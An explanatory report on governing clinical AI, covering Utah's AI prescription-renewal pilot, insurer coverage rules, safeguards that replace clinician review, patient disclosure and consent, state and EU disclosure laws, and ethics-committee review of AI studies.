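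Even 250 renewals without serious harm would be consistent with a true rate of such harm of about 1.2%. The monthly sample is a weak check on rare errors. If 10 of 2,000 renewals in a month were dangerous, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including any of them, and the patient would already have the drug by the time of the review.

The software must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can send it to a doctor.

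#### What the dispensing record leaves out

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledged that dispensing records do not reliably show laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. It still recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth visit. It was concerned about access because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with little more information, though it conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient.

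The office's other argument, that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weaker because the list includes metformin and lisinopril, and doctors normally check kidney function in patients who take either. The same memorandum proposed requiring recent laboratory results for the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (for headaches).

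#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Without prior review, about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests would have gone to a pharmacy without the information a doctor wanted. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

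Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has started an independent review. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the reviewers relied on the information the AI had gathered and might not notice a question it had failed to ask. A better test would have a second doctor interview some of the patients and read their full records without seeing the AI's recommendation.

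Doctronic must report monthly on renewals, refusals, complaints, and how often doctors agree with the AI. It must also report any harm it learns of. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

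#### Liability and the named doctor

The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic had obtained such insurance. The signed agreement doesn't require insurance, so a state that copies it should add that requirement.

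Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. The office says in its answers that the licensing standards for these physicians have not changed, but in the signed agreement the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she has no direct contact with the patient. The name therefore gives patients less protection than they might assume.

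#### Objections from medical bodies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April it called for immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first phase. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, also warned of serious risks if AI renewed prescriptions without physician input.

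Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, raised a different concern in *JAMA Health Forum*: "scope creep", in which a company expands a tool after people have accepted it and faces less scrutiny the second time. Utah has already approved a broader use of AI by another company. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health's software began writing first-time acne prescriptions on 5 October. It can choose only among eight creams and gels, which carry less risk than many of Doctronic's drugs, but it also makes the diagnosis. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Doctronic's pilot would have been easier to trust with the same arrangement from the start.

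### Insurers' decisions on coverage

Insurers use software to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary. A wrong denial can leave the patient without the treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. It therefore makes sense to let software approve requests on its own but require a person to make any denial.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's AI tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about a group. Washington and Utah also limit AI in coverage decisions. An insurer working in several states should check whether each law covers all denials or only some, and whether a person must examine the case or merely approve the result. State laws generally do not cover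 employers that pay for their staff's care directly, or Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public programme for older and disabled people.

Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Federal guidance from February 2024 allows algorithms to assist with these decisions, but an insurer may not end a patient's nursing-home care just because software predicted that she would be ready to leave by a certain date.

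Little public evidence shows whether insurers comply. According to KFF, a health policy research group, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients and providers appealed only 11.7% of these denials, so the right of appeal protected few people. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, though these cases were probably stronger than average. The figures do not identify which denials involved AI.

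Required human review can also become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple sorting tool. The episode predates these laws, but it shows why regulators should ask how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they reject the software's recommendation, and how many denials are overturned on appeal.

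### What can replace the review

These cases suggest six substitutes for a clinician's review. Each works only under certain conditions.

| Safeguard | When it is enough | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Any remaining error is mild, or someone will soon find it | Users stretch the task, for example by screening a patient who already has blurred vision |
| Prospective trial | It covers the same patients and use, and independently checks negative results too | Doctors only confirm what the tool has told them |
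| Refusal on poor input | The tool can detect the fault, and a person takes over the case | The data are wrong but plausible |
| Fast route to a human | The patient can tell that something is wrong, and help arrives before harm does | The disease has no symptoms, or few people use the route |
| Sampled audits | Errors are reversible and common enough to appear in the sample | Errors are rare and severe |
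| Named liable party | That party controls the risk and can pay | Money cannot repair the harm, or the name is only a formality |

Liability and audits mostly work after the event, so they cannot replace proper testing. For a low-risk task with reversible errors, a good trial, reliable refusal of cases the tool can't handle, and regular audits may be enough to let it decide without a clinician's review. Hospitals should keep that review where a single error could kill someone.

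### If the kidney tool booked the test itself

Suppose the hospital lets the kidney tool book the confirmatory test without asking a doctor. The tool would then be a medical device under American law, and California's AB 1979 might prohibit the arrangement if ordering the test is a function reserved for licensed professionals. Where the law allows it, the case for autonomy is fairly good, because a wrong flag leads only to an unneeded test. The hospital should still set these conditions:

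- The tool may book the test for adults in general practice, and do nothing else. It must not diagnose, change a drug or tell anyone that her kidneys are healthy.
- The maker has run a prospective trial in similar clinics, with targets fixed in advance. Participants without a flag also had the confirmatory test, so that the trial counted the missed cases.
- The tool books nothing if the creatinine result is missing, too old or in an unexpected unit, or differs sharply from the patient's earlier results. A clinician reviews these cases within a set time. The last check might catch a misfiled blood result, though not one that happens to look normal for the patient.
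- The patient can decline the test or speak to a clinician first, and doctors can still order it for anyone who worries them.
- A named doctor receives every result. This is easy to overlook, because no doctor ordered the test and an abnormal result could sit unread.
- Each month, staff check a random sample of bookings and offer the test to some patients without a flag. The hospital suspends automatic booking if accuracy falls below the agreed level.
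- The maker accepts liability for errors within the intended use and shows proof of insurance. The hospital accepts responsibility for its data and for following up results.

The hospital also needs enough laboratory capacity. With the accuracy figures used earlier and a prevalence of 1%, screening 10,000 patients would lead to 1,075 test bookings and find 85 cases, and no doctor would cancel the obvious mistakes. If the laboratory cannot handle that many tests promptly, the hospital should raise the threshold or keep a doctor's review.

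## Telling patients that AI is involved

A patient can have the confirmatory kidney test without learning that software suggested it. The hospital has to decide whether and when to tell her, how much to say, and what she can do with the information. Disclosure laws settle some of these questions for some tools, and the hospital has to settle the rest in its own policy.

### What consent law requires

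A doctor needs informed consent before she treats a patient, and courts use one of two tests to decide whether she disclosed enough. Under the physician-based test, she must disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose in the same situation. Under the patient-based test, she must disclose "material" information, which is what a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding whether to accept the treatment. American states are split roughly evenly between the two tests, and the UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based one in 2015.

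The physician-based test currently weighs against telling patients about AI, because few doctors mention the software they use. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors rarely discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers, rule-based risk scores or online medical references with patients, even though these tools affect treatment. The usual reasoning is that patients care about a doctor's judgement, not how she reached it.

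The result of the patient-based test depends on the decision. If the doctor has read the record and can explain why a kidney test makes sense, telling the patient about the software adds little. If the software's flag is her only reason, its accuracy is the main argument for the kidney test, and a reasonable patient would probably want to know that.

Courts have rarely had to decide such cases. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosing AI in most cases, though there are exceptions. Hospitals should also keep different permissions separate. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* distinguishes consent to the treatment, the relevance of AI to that consent, and the lawful use of the patient's data. A signed surgical consent form does not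 settle whether a software company may keep the patient's records.

### The framework of Mello and colleagues

Mello and colleagues published their framework in *JAMA* in July 2025. The hospital chooses among asking the patient's permission, telling her, and doing neither. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets out the two considerations behind that choice:

- The risk of physical harm depends on how likely the tool is to be wrong, how likely the error is to reach the patient, and how badly it could hurt her.
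- The patient's opportunity to act depends on whether she can opt out, or change her behaviour in a way that serves her interests.

The hospital can use its results from tests with deliberately planted errors to estimate how many of the tool's mistakes will get past the clinician. If the risk is serious and the patient has a real choice, the hospital should normally ask for her consent. If she has no separate choice about the tool but could use the information, the hospital should tell her that AI is involved. If the risk is low and there is nothing for her to do, the hospital doesn't need to ask or tell her.

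The hardest case is a high-risk tool that the patient can do nothing about, such as a sepsis alarm for someone who is unconscious. Telling her that AI is involved would not protect her, so the hospital has to make the tool safe without her help.

### Four uses

Suppose a patient messages her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. AI drafts a reply, and a nurse checks and sends it. Ibuprofen can harm people with weak kidneys, and the nurse might miss a wrong answer. The patient can protect herself by asking again or mentioning a kidney problem, so the clinic should tell her that AI drafted the reply, and one line is enough. Under this framework, a message that only confirms an appointment needs no notice.

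An AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The physical risk is usually modest, although a wrong dose in the note could mislead the next doctor. The clinic should still ask the patient's permission, because the doctor can turn the scribe off and write the note herself. Physicians Practice (2026) suggests that doctors offer to explain the tool "or turn it off at any time". TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening* describes a study that recommended asking at several points and letting patients agree for some kinds of visit but not others. A patient may not mind a recording of a check-up but object to one of a conversation about violence at home. Clinics also have a legal reason to ask. *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, points to recent class actions over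 consent to these recordings.

The hospital should tell every adult whose record the kidney tool reads that the tool is in use. If doctors mention it only when they recommend the test, patients whose disease it misses will not hear of it, and they are the people it is most likely to harm. These patients could use the information, for example by reporting swollen ankles instead of assuming that their kidneys are healthy because the tool did not flag them. The hospital does not need a signature from each patient, because the tool only suggests a test, which the patient can still refuse.

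The framework was not designed for an autonomous eye screen. Mello and colleagues said they focused on tools with human oversight because autonomous AI is rare in health care (Stanford Health Policy, 2025). Their two considerations still clearly imply that staff should ask patients before taking the photographs, because no clinician would catch a false negative, the harm could be loss of sight, and patients can choose an eye doctor instead. When they ask, staff should explain that the device does not look for glaucoma. Rose, who has written separate guidance on notification and consent, told Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, that "the riskier the AI, the more we want to involve patients".

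### When to tell patients, and how much

Patients need to know that AI is involved while they can still act on that information. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports on focus groups in which many participants wanted to hear about AI before anyone used it in their care. One wanted time to think about it before seeing the doctor. The kidney tool reads records before the appointment, so the hospital should send its notice in advance. The doctor can add a sentence about the tool if she recommends the test. In an emergency, staff can explain the AI later.

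Mello lists six things to disclose: that the organisation uses an AI tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and the clinician's role, why the organisation believes it improves care, how the organisation monitors it (including in subgroups), and any choice the patient has. That is a lot for a short visit. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a layered disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says one sentence about the AI, gives a 30-second summary of its use and limits, and offers a link to more detail. The clinician then asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds and where it falls short.

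Asking patients to repeat the main points is a good way to find misunderstandings, but spending 90 seconds on this with each of 25 patients would take a doctor almost 38 minutes a day. Spoken explanations make most sense when the clinic is asking permission, and a short written notice can be used in other cases.

### What patients say they want

Mello and colleagues collected results from several recent US surveys. Sixty percent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. In the survey on notification, 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to know about AI in their care. Such questions are easy to agree with because they leave out how many notices a patient might receive.

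Smaller studies show which uses of AI matter most to patients. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients rated it important or very important to be told about every use of AI in their care, and 30 said the same about being told how it was used. In the discussions, however, some were content not to be told about AI used for scheduling appointments, but wanted to know about its use in diagnosis, surgery and monitoring. One patient wanted this information in order to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

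In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, another focus-group study, patient advocates and ethicists often favoured telling patients at the point of care, while physicians worried that this would overwhelm patients and add administrative work. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. But patients seldom have a view about sutures, and the surveys suggest that many do have one about AI.

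### What disclosure does to trust

Unlike surveys about preferences, experiments can show how people react to a disclosure. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Reis and colleagues gave 2,280 participants the same medical advice but varied its supposed source. People who believed that AI had helped to produce the advice, even under a doctor's supervision, rated it as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it.

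The effect may be smaller for messages from a patient's own clinic. In 2025, Cavalier and colleagues asked about 1,450 people in a Duke University survey to judge replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred the AI-drafted replies but were slightly less satisfied when the reply named AI as the author. More than three-quarters were satisfied whichever author the reply named.

In both experiments, people judged written scenarios, so the results don't show whether patients would skip a test or leave a clinic. Disclosure may well reduce trust a little, but that is a weak reason for secrecy. If a patient trusts a recommendation less because she knows its source, the source matters to her decision. A clinic that hides it also risks losing more trust when she finds out, and Mello notes that the use of AI will come to light in litigation. Experiments like these are better used to improve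 the wording of disclosures, for instance by testing whether patients react differently when told what the doctor checked.

*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) cites a web-based experiment by Park (2024) with 1,000 respondents in South Korea. They considered information about the source of a doctor's advice more important when the source was an AI tool than when it was a human radiologist. This supports treating the use of AI as material under the patient-based test, at least for diagnosis.

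### The case for wider rights

Ploug and colleagues propose that, beyond being notified, patients should have rights to consent to the use of AI, to obtain a second opinion and to refuse AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. Patients cannot exercise any of these rights without knowing that AI is involved, so each one implies a duty to tell them.

Refusal is the most controversial of the three. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (Hatherley, 2024) distinguishes a weak right to refuse decisions made entirely by AI from a strong right to refuse any involvement of AI. Only the strong right would cover AI that supports a clinician's decision. Ploug and Holm (2020) defended the strong right, arguing that people should be free to act on rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of important institutions.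 Hatherley replies that this argument would let patients refuse any practice they have rational concerns about, including managed care, in which insurers control costs and treatment.

His reply rebuts that defence, but a patient may have better reasons to refuse. A 30-year-old who learns that the kidney tool's maker tested it on few people under 40 has a specific doubt about her own care. Temsah and colleagues accept such reasons, along with worries about privacy and weak human oversight. They also distinguish between asking a hospital to stop using a tool and asking it to provide an alternative. The hospital can probably exclude one record from the kidney tool easily. If the patient also wants a specialist to search her record by hand each month, she is asking for staff time that other patients need.

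The doctor should explain the consequences of refusal neutrally. The patient who opts out of the kidney tool, for example, loses the chance that it will spot something her doctor misses. Temsah and colleagues recommend finding out what she objects to, explaining which uses staff can avoid, and recording what they agree. They also say that refusal should not lead to coercion or worse care.

A right to a second opinion is easier to defend, but it isn't always useful. A patient facing major surgery on a tool's recommendation has good reason to want another doctor's view. For the kidney tool, the confirmatory test is already a better check than a second opinion.

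### The case against routine disclosure

Patients could miss the important notices if they receive too many. In *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, Ellertson and Sharp (2025) imagine a hospital that used AI to choose a supplier of hand sanitiser, and ask whether every bottle should carry a label. They think such notices would soon overwhelm patients. According to the Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics research, Mello and colleagues agree that telling patients about every tool is impractical and not always in patients' interests.

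Consent can also be meaningless. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) describes the forms patients sign on arrival, which few read or understand. Patients can accept all the terms or go without care at that clinic. Adding a line about AI to such a form would neither inform them nor give them a choice.

Their more serious objection is that consent may become an excuse for using a poor tool. They discuss the legal scholar Glenn Cohen's view that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor has no good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that a reasonable patient would want to know this. But they argue that asking for her consent does not make it ethical to use a tool that the doctor has reason to think is faulty.

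Hatherley makes a similar argument against any moral duty to tell patients about decision support. Supporters of this duty point to the risks of cyberattacks, poor performance in new settings and bias. He thinks the risk of cyberattacks is exaggerated, and that hospitals, regulators and makers should reduce the other two risks before patients encounter the tool. He also sees a double standard in asking doctors to disclose an algorithm's bias but not their own. He argues that a duty to disclose could let all these parties shift responsibility to a patient who had supposedly accepted the risk.

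Hatherley is right that telling patients about AI must not replace testing it. But some limits remain after good testing, such as the kidney tool's missed cases, and patients can help make up for them. The trials with planted errors suggest that clinicians are more inclined to follow algorithms than to distrust them, at least for the tasks they tested, whereas Hatherley suggests the opposite may be true. He also asks whether a doctor who says nothing does something wrong. Even if she does not, a hospital can have good reasons to tell patients.

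*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* gives some of those reasons: a patient who knows that AI contributed to her scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that nobody else would notice. The hospital can keep these benefits and avoid most of the harm if it notifies patients only about tools that matter, and uses only tools it would be willing to use on a patient who never reads the notice.

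### The disclosure laws

The United States has no general federal duty to tell patients that AI is involved in their care. Holland & Knight noted in May 2026 that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in health care, and states have made some rules of their own. The table lists the main rules on patient care, with two European ones for comparison.

| Law | What triggers it | What patients must learn | Exception or limit |
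|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, from 1 January 2025 | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's health | That AI generated it, and how to reach a person | Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed; administrative messages |
| Texas SB 1188, from 1 September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the record | That the practitioner uses AI | No exception for tools that a clinician reviews |
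| Texas HB 149, from 1 January 2026 | AI is used in relation to a health care service or treatment | That the patient is interacting with AI, in clear and plain language, by the day the service begins | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible |
| Rhode Island and Louisiana, from 22 June and 1 August 2026 | AI records or documents a visit | That AI is doing so | Does not extend to diagnostic tools |
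| Maine and Colorado, from 29 July and 12 August 2026 | AI records or transcribes a therapy session | The purpose of the AI, in writing; the client must consent | Therapy only |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), from 2 August 2026 | A person interacts directly with an AI system | That it is AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from 2 December 2027 | A high-risk system makes or assists a decision about a person | That they are subject to the system | Annex III uses only |

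The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires the AI disclaimer at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the beginning and end of an audio message. Messages reviewed by a clinician are exempt, which gives clinics a reason to have every draft read, but the law doesn't say how careful the review must be. A nurse could skim 50 drafts and miss the errors, and the patients would still lose their right to know that AI was involved. Clinics can avoid this by keeping the disclaimer in reviewed messages too.

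The two Texas laws overlap. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* clearly covers recommendations based on a patient's record, but the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the law does not specify how physicians should disclose their AI use. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

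HB 149, now part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), is less clear because it applies when AI is used "in relation to" care but requires a statement that the patient is "interacting with" AI. Only the doctor interacts with the kidney tool. *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, from the law firm AGG, describes the duty as covering virtually any AI used in care, while the medical association describes it as covering AI that patients interact with. A practice that tells all its patients about the tool does not have to guess which interpretation a court would adopt. The disclosure can be a link to a web page. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the practice 60 days to correct the violation.

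Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes newer laws in Maine and Colorado. Maine requires therapists to explain how they will store and delete session data, and whether anyone will use it for training. Colorado rewrote its broad AI law in May 2026 but largely exempted FDA-regulated medical devices and health care providers covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA. Knutsson, who writes about technology for Fox News, reports that Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI and extends disclosure rules to licensed occupations, including health professionals.

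In Europe, Article 26(11) would cover AI that triages emergency patients, but not the kidney tool. National law may go further. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The doctor would have to disclose the kidney tool in Texas and Italy, but not under AB 3030 in California, because the tool does not write to patients. A hospital group that works in several places may find it simplest to use one notice everywhere.

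### A notice for the kidney tool

The hospital could send this invented notice to every adult whose record the tool will read:

> **How we use AI to look for kidney disease**
>
> We use an artificial intelligence (AI) tool to help find kidney disease early. It checks the test results and diagnoses in your record and alerts your doctor if you may need a kidney test. Your doctor decides whether to recommend the test, and you decide whether to have it. The tool can be wrong. It misses about 15 in every 100 people who have kidney disease, and we know less about how well it works in people under 40. If you have swollen ankles, foamy urine or any other concern, please tell us, even if nobody has offered you a test. If you do not want the tool to check your record, you can call [number] or tell the reception desk. Your doctor can still check your kidneys, but will not get the tool's suggestions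 about you. You can also ask us for those suggestions or tell us about a mistake in your record.

A page linked from the notice, rather than the notice itself, should explain how the hospital monitors the tool and why it believes the tool improves care. The page should also cover the tool's results in different groups and what happens to the data. Provided the doctor has checked the blood result, she can add when she recommends the test: "The software picked up a rise in one of your blood results. I've checked it, and I think the test is worth doing."

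The hospital must be able to keep each promise it makes in the notice. If the software cannot exclude an individual patient's record, the hospital should say so in the notice and offer only the choice to decline the test. Someone also has to answer calls to the telephone number, pass corrections to the right department and confirm that an opt-out has worked.

Before sending the notice, staff should show it to a small, varied group of patients, including some with limited reading skills or a different first language. They should ask each one who decides about the test, how to opt out, and what it means if the tool doesn't flag them. If several think not being flagged means their kidneys are healthy, the hospital should rewrite the notice, because that mistake could keep a sick patient from seeking care.

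## Reviewing a study in which AI affects participants

An ethics committee reviewing a study that uses AI needs to know what happens to a participant when the software is wrong, but the study plan often leaves this out.

In the United States, two sets of federal rules govern this review. The Common Rule covers research on people that most federal agencies conduct or fund, and many institutions also apply it to their other studies. The FDA has separate rules for studies of medical devices, whoever funds them. Neither set of rules covers AI in much detail, but two guides provide some of what is missing.

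SACHRP, the committee that advised the US health department (HHS) on protecting research participants, wrote *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). Its recommendations were advisory, and HHS ended the committee on 31 March 2025. According to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026), the federal office in charge of the Common Rule has lost staff, including its director. Ethics committees should therefore not count on new federal advice soon.

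The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) is a toolkit that the MRCT Center, a research policy centre linked to Harvard, wrote with WCG, a company that provides ethics review. It starts with seven questions, based mainly on the Common Rule, that a committee answers to find the right level of review.

### Testing the AI, or using it to run the study

A study may test an AI tool, as when researchers compare clinics with and without the kidney tool, or it may use AI to run part of a study of something else, such as a drug. The AI's errors affect participants in different ways in these two kinds of study.

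| What the AI does | Error | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the diagnosis or advice that the study is testing | Misses a disease or recommends the wrong treatment | The participant gets late or wrong care if her doctor relies on the output |
| Finds eligible people | Includes someone who should not take the drug | She may have a reaction that the entry criteria should have prevented |
| Finds eligible people | Excludes someone who qualifies | She never hears of the trial, and its results may not apply to people like her |
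| Assigns treatment | Shifts the odds towards the worse treatment, for example because one group's results arrive late | More participants receive the worse treatment |
| Adjusts doses | Sets a dose too high or too low | Overdose, or an untreated illness |
| Spots adverse events | Misses a reaction | The participant stays on the drug, and the drug looks safer than it is |

Investigators testing an AI tool look for its errors, but those using one in a drug trial are focused on the drug and may mistake an AI error for a drug effect. The hardest errors to notice are those that wrongly exclude people from a study, because nobody follows up with people who never joined.

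The MRCT Center separates AI as the intervention from AI in the "administration of research", which includes recruitment, and says that administrative uses could fall outside an ethics committee's remit. But its toolkit also lists selecting participants and detecting adverse events among the uses of AI in trials that call for heightened scrutiny. The committee should base its scrutiny on what the software can do to people, however the investigator labels it. The Common Rule makes fair selection of participants a condition of approval, so software that decides who is invited falls within the committee's remit.

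### Is it research or quality improvement?

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that only wants to improve its own service is usually doing quality improvement, which generally doesn't need ethics committee review. The MRCT Center warns that this may change if the team intends to apply the lessons more widely.

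Some developers argue that collecting data to train or validate a model is not research either. SACHRP accepted this only where the algorithm will be used only on the original dataset. If the developer wants to use it on other people or on future data, the committee said, the work resembles developing a laboratory test and should get the same oversight. The committee added this comparison in the three months after HHS published an earlier version in July 2022.

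A hospital might offer the confirmatory kidney test to 200 patients the tool did not flag. This is probably quality improvement if the hospital only wants to know how many cases the tool misses locally, but it is research if the hospital designed the exercise to tell other hospitals how well the tool works. A plan to publish does not by itself make the project research, because hospitals also publish accounts of local projects.

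Patients give the same blood sample whether a project is called research or quality improvement, so a hospital should have someone outside the project check the risks even when the law does not require a committee. Calling a project "quality improvement" also does not exempt it from FDA's device rules, which apply to studies of whether a device is safe or effective, regardless of whether the knowledge is generalizable.

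### Who counts as a participant?

Under the Common Rule, participants include patients whose care the tool influences and those in the comparison group. They also include people whose named records the tool reads and rejects, even if they never learn of the study. The committee decides separately whether it can waive their consent.

SACHRP rejected an argument that a developer might use to avoid the definition of a human subject, which covers people about whom researchers obtain data. The argument is that records used only to find general patterns are not really "about" the people in them. SACHRP considered this test a needless complication that the regulation's drafters had not intended.

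Clinicians are participants too if a study collects data about them by intervening in their work, for example to measure how often each doctor follows wrong advice from the tool. A doctor's employer might use a poor result against her, or a patient's lawyer might ask for it. The protocol should bar managers from seeing individual results and specify who can. A nurse who only operates the software is not a participant if the study records nothing about her, but the MRCT Center still wants the risk assessment to cover harm to the tool's users.

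Research that only reruns a model on old records may be exempt from most of the Common Rule. SACHRP thought this exemption fit AI poorly because its drafters did not foresee how easily someone could combine datasets to identify people. The committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting participants well. The exemption covers only the reuse of data, so it doesn't apply to a study in which the tool influences anyone's care.

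A study may also harm people who are not participants. Under the Common Rule, the research risks that a committee considers should not include the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. According to SACHRP, most committees would take this to exclude harm to groups, such as the harm done when a model reinforces existing bias. A committee can still object that a tool selects too few young people for the study under review, and it can ask for results by age group so that later users know about the problem.

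### Is the tool an investigational device?

The committee should begin with the four criteria that determine whether software is a device under US law. MRCT Center's toolkit lists them but predates FDA's January 2026 guidance, so a committee that uses the toolkit should also read the guidance.

If the tool is a device and the study examines its safety or effectiveness, the study falls into one of three classes:

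- **Significant risk.** The device could seriously harm participants, for instance because it plays an important part in diagnosis or treatment. The sponsor needs FDA's approval, called an investigational device exemption, as well as the committee's.
- **Non-significant risk.** The committee's approval is enough, and the sponsor follows a shorter list of duties on matters such as labelling, monitoring and records.
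- **Exempt.** This class includes many marketed devices used as labelled. It also includes diagnostic devices whose testing is non-invasive, provided that doctors confirm the result by an established method. The study still needs ethics review.

The sponsor proposes the risk class, the committee can disagree, and FDA makes the final decision. A tool that sets insulin doses would probably count as significant risk. A study of the kidney tool would probably be exempt, because a confirmatory test follows every flag. The study would lose that exemption if doctors began treatment based on the flag alone.

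Software that only compares records with a trial's entry criteria is probably not a device, because nobody uses it to diagnose or treat. But the MRCT Center notes that software whose output determines who can safely take the drug can be a companion diagnostic, which may need its own device determination.

### What can a wrong output do?

Research carries minimal risk if the likely harm is no greater than what people encounter in daily life or routine examinations. The full committee must review any research that carries more risk.

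A tool's risk to participants depends on the consequences of its errors as well as their frequency. An investigator should take a plausible wrong output and trace who would see it, what they would do next, how soon anyone would notice the error, and whether they could undo the damage. A wrong kidney flag leads to an unnecessary test, while a wrong insulin dose at bedtime could cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar before anyone looks at the record. Even if both tools erred once in 100 outputs, only the kidney tool might qualify as minimal risk.

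SACHRP expected most AI research that needs Common Rule review to be minimal risk, but it was discussing studies that use existing data. Investigators should not cite that view for a trial in which software changes someone's treatment.

The committee should count only the risk that the study adds. If doctors at the hospital already use the dosing tool, a study that records the results adds little risk. If a pharmacist would otherwise have checked each participant's dose, the study removes a safeguard, and the researchers must justify removing it.

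### Who can overrule it?

The MRCT Center asks whether the AI will act without supervision and how the researchers will preserve human judgement in critical decisions. The right answers to both questions depend on the task.

A treating doctor must be able to refuse any dose or recommendation she thinks unsafe, and must have the time and information that clinician review requires in ordinary care. Treatment assignment needs a different rule, under which investigators can stop an unsafe treatment but cannot switch the participant to the other one within the trial. If investigators could move participants into the group they preferred, sicker people might end up in one group and the comparison would fail.

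A person should be able to reverse the software's decision to include or exclude someone, using the written entry criteria and recording the reason. Any investigator should be able to add an adverse event that the software missed. Two people should be required to delete one that it found, and at least one of them should not know which treatment the participant received.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

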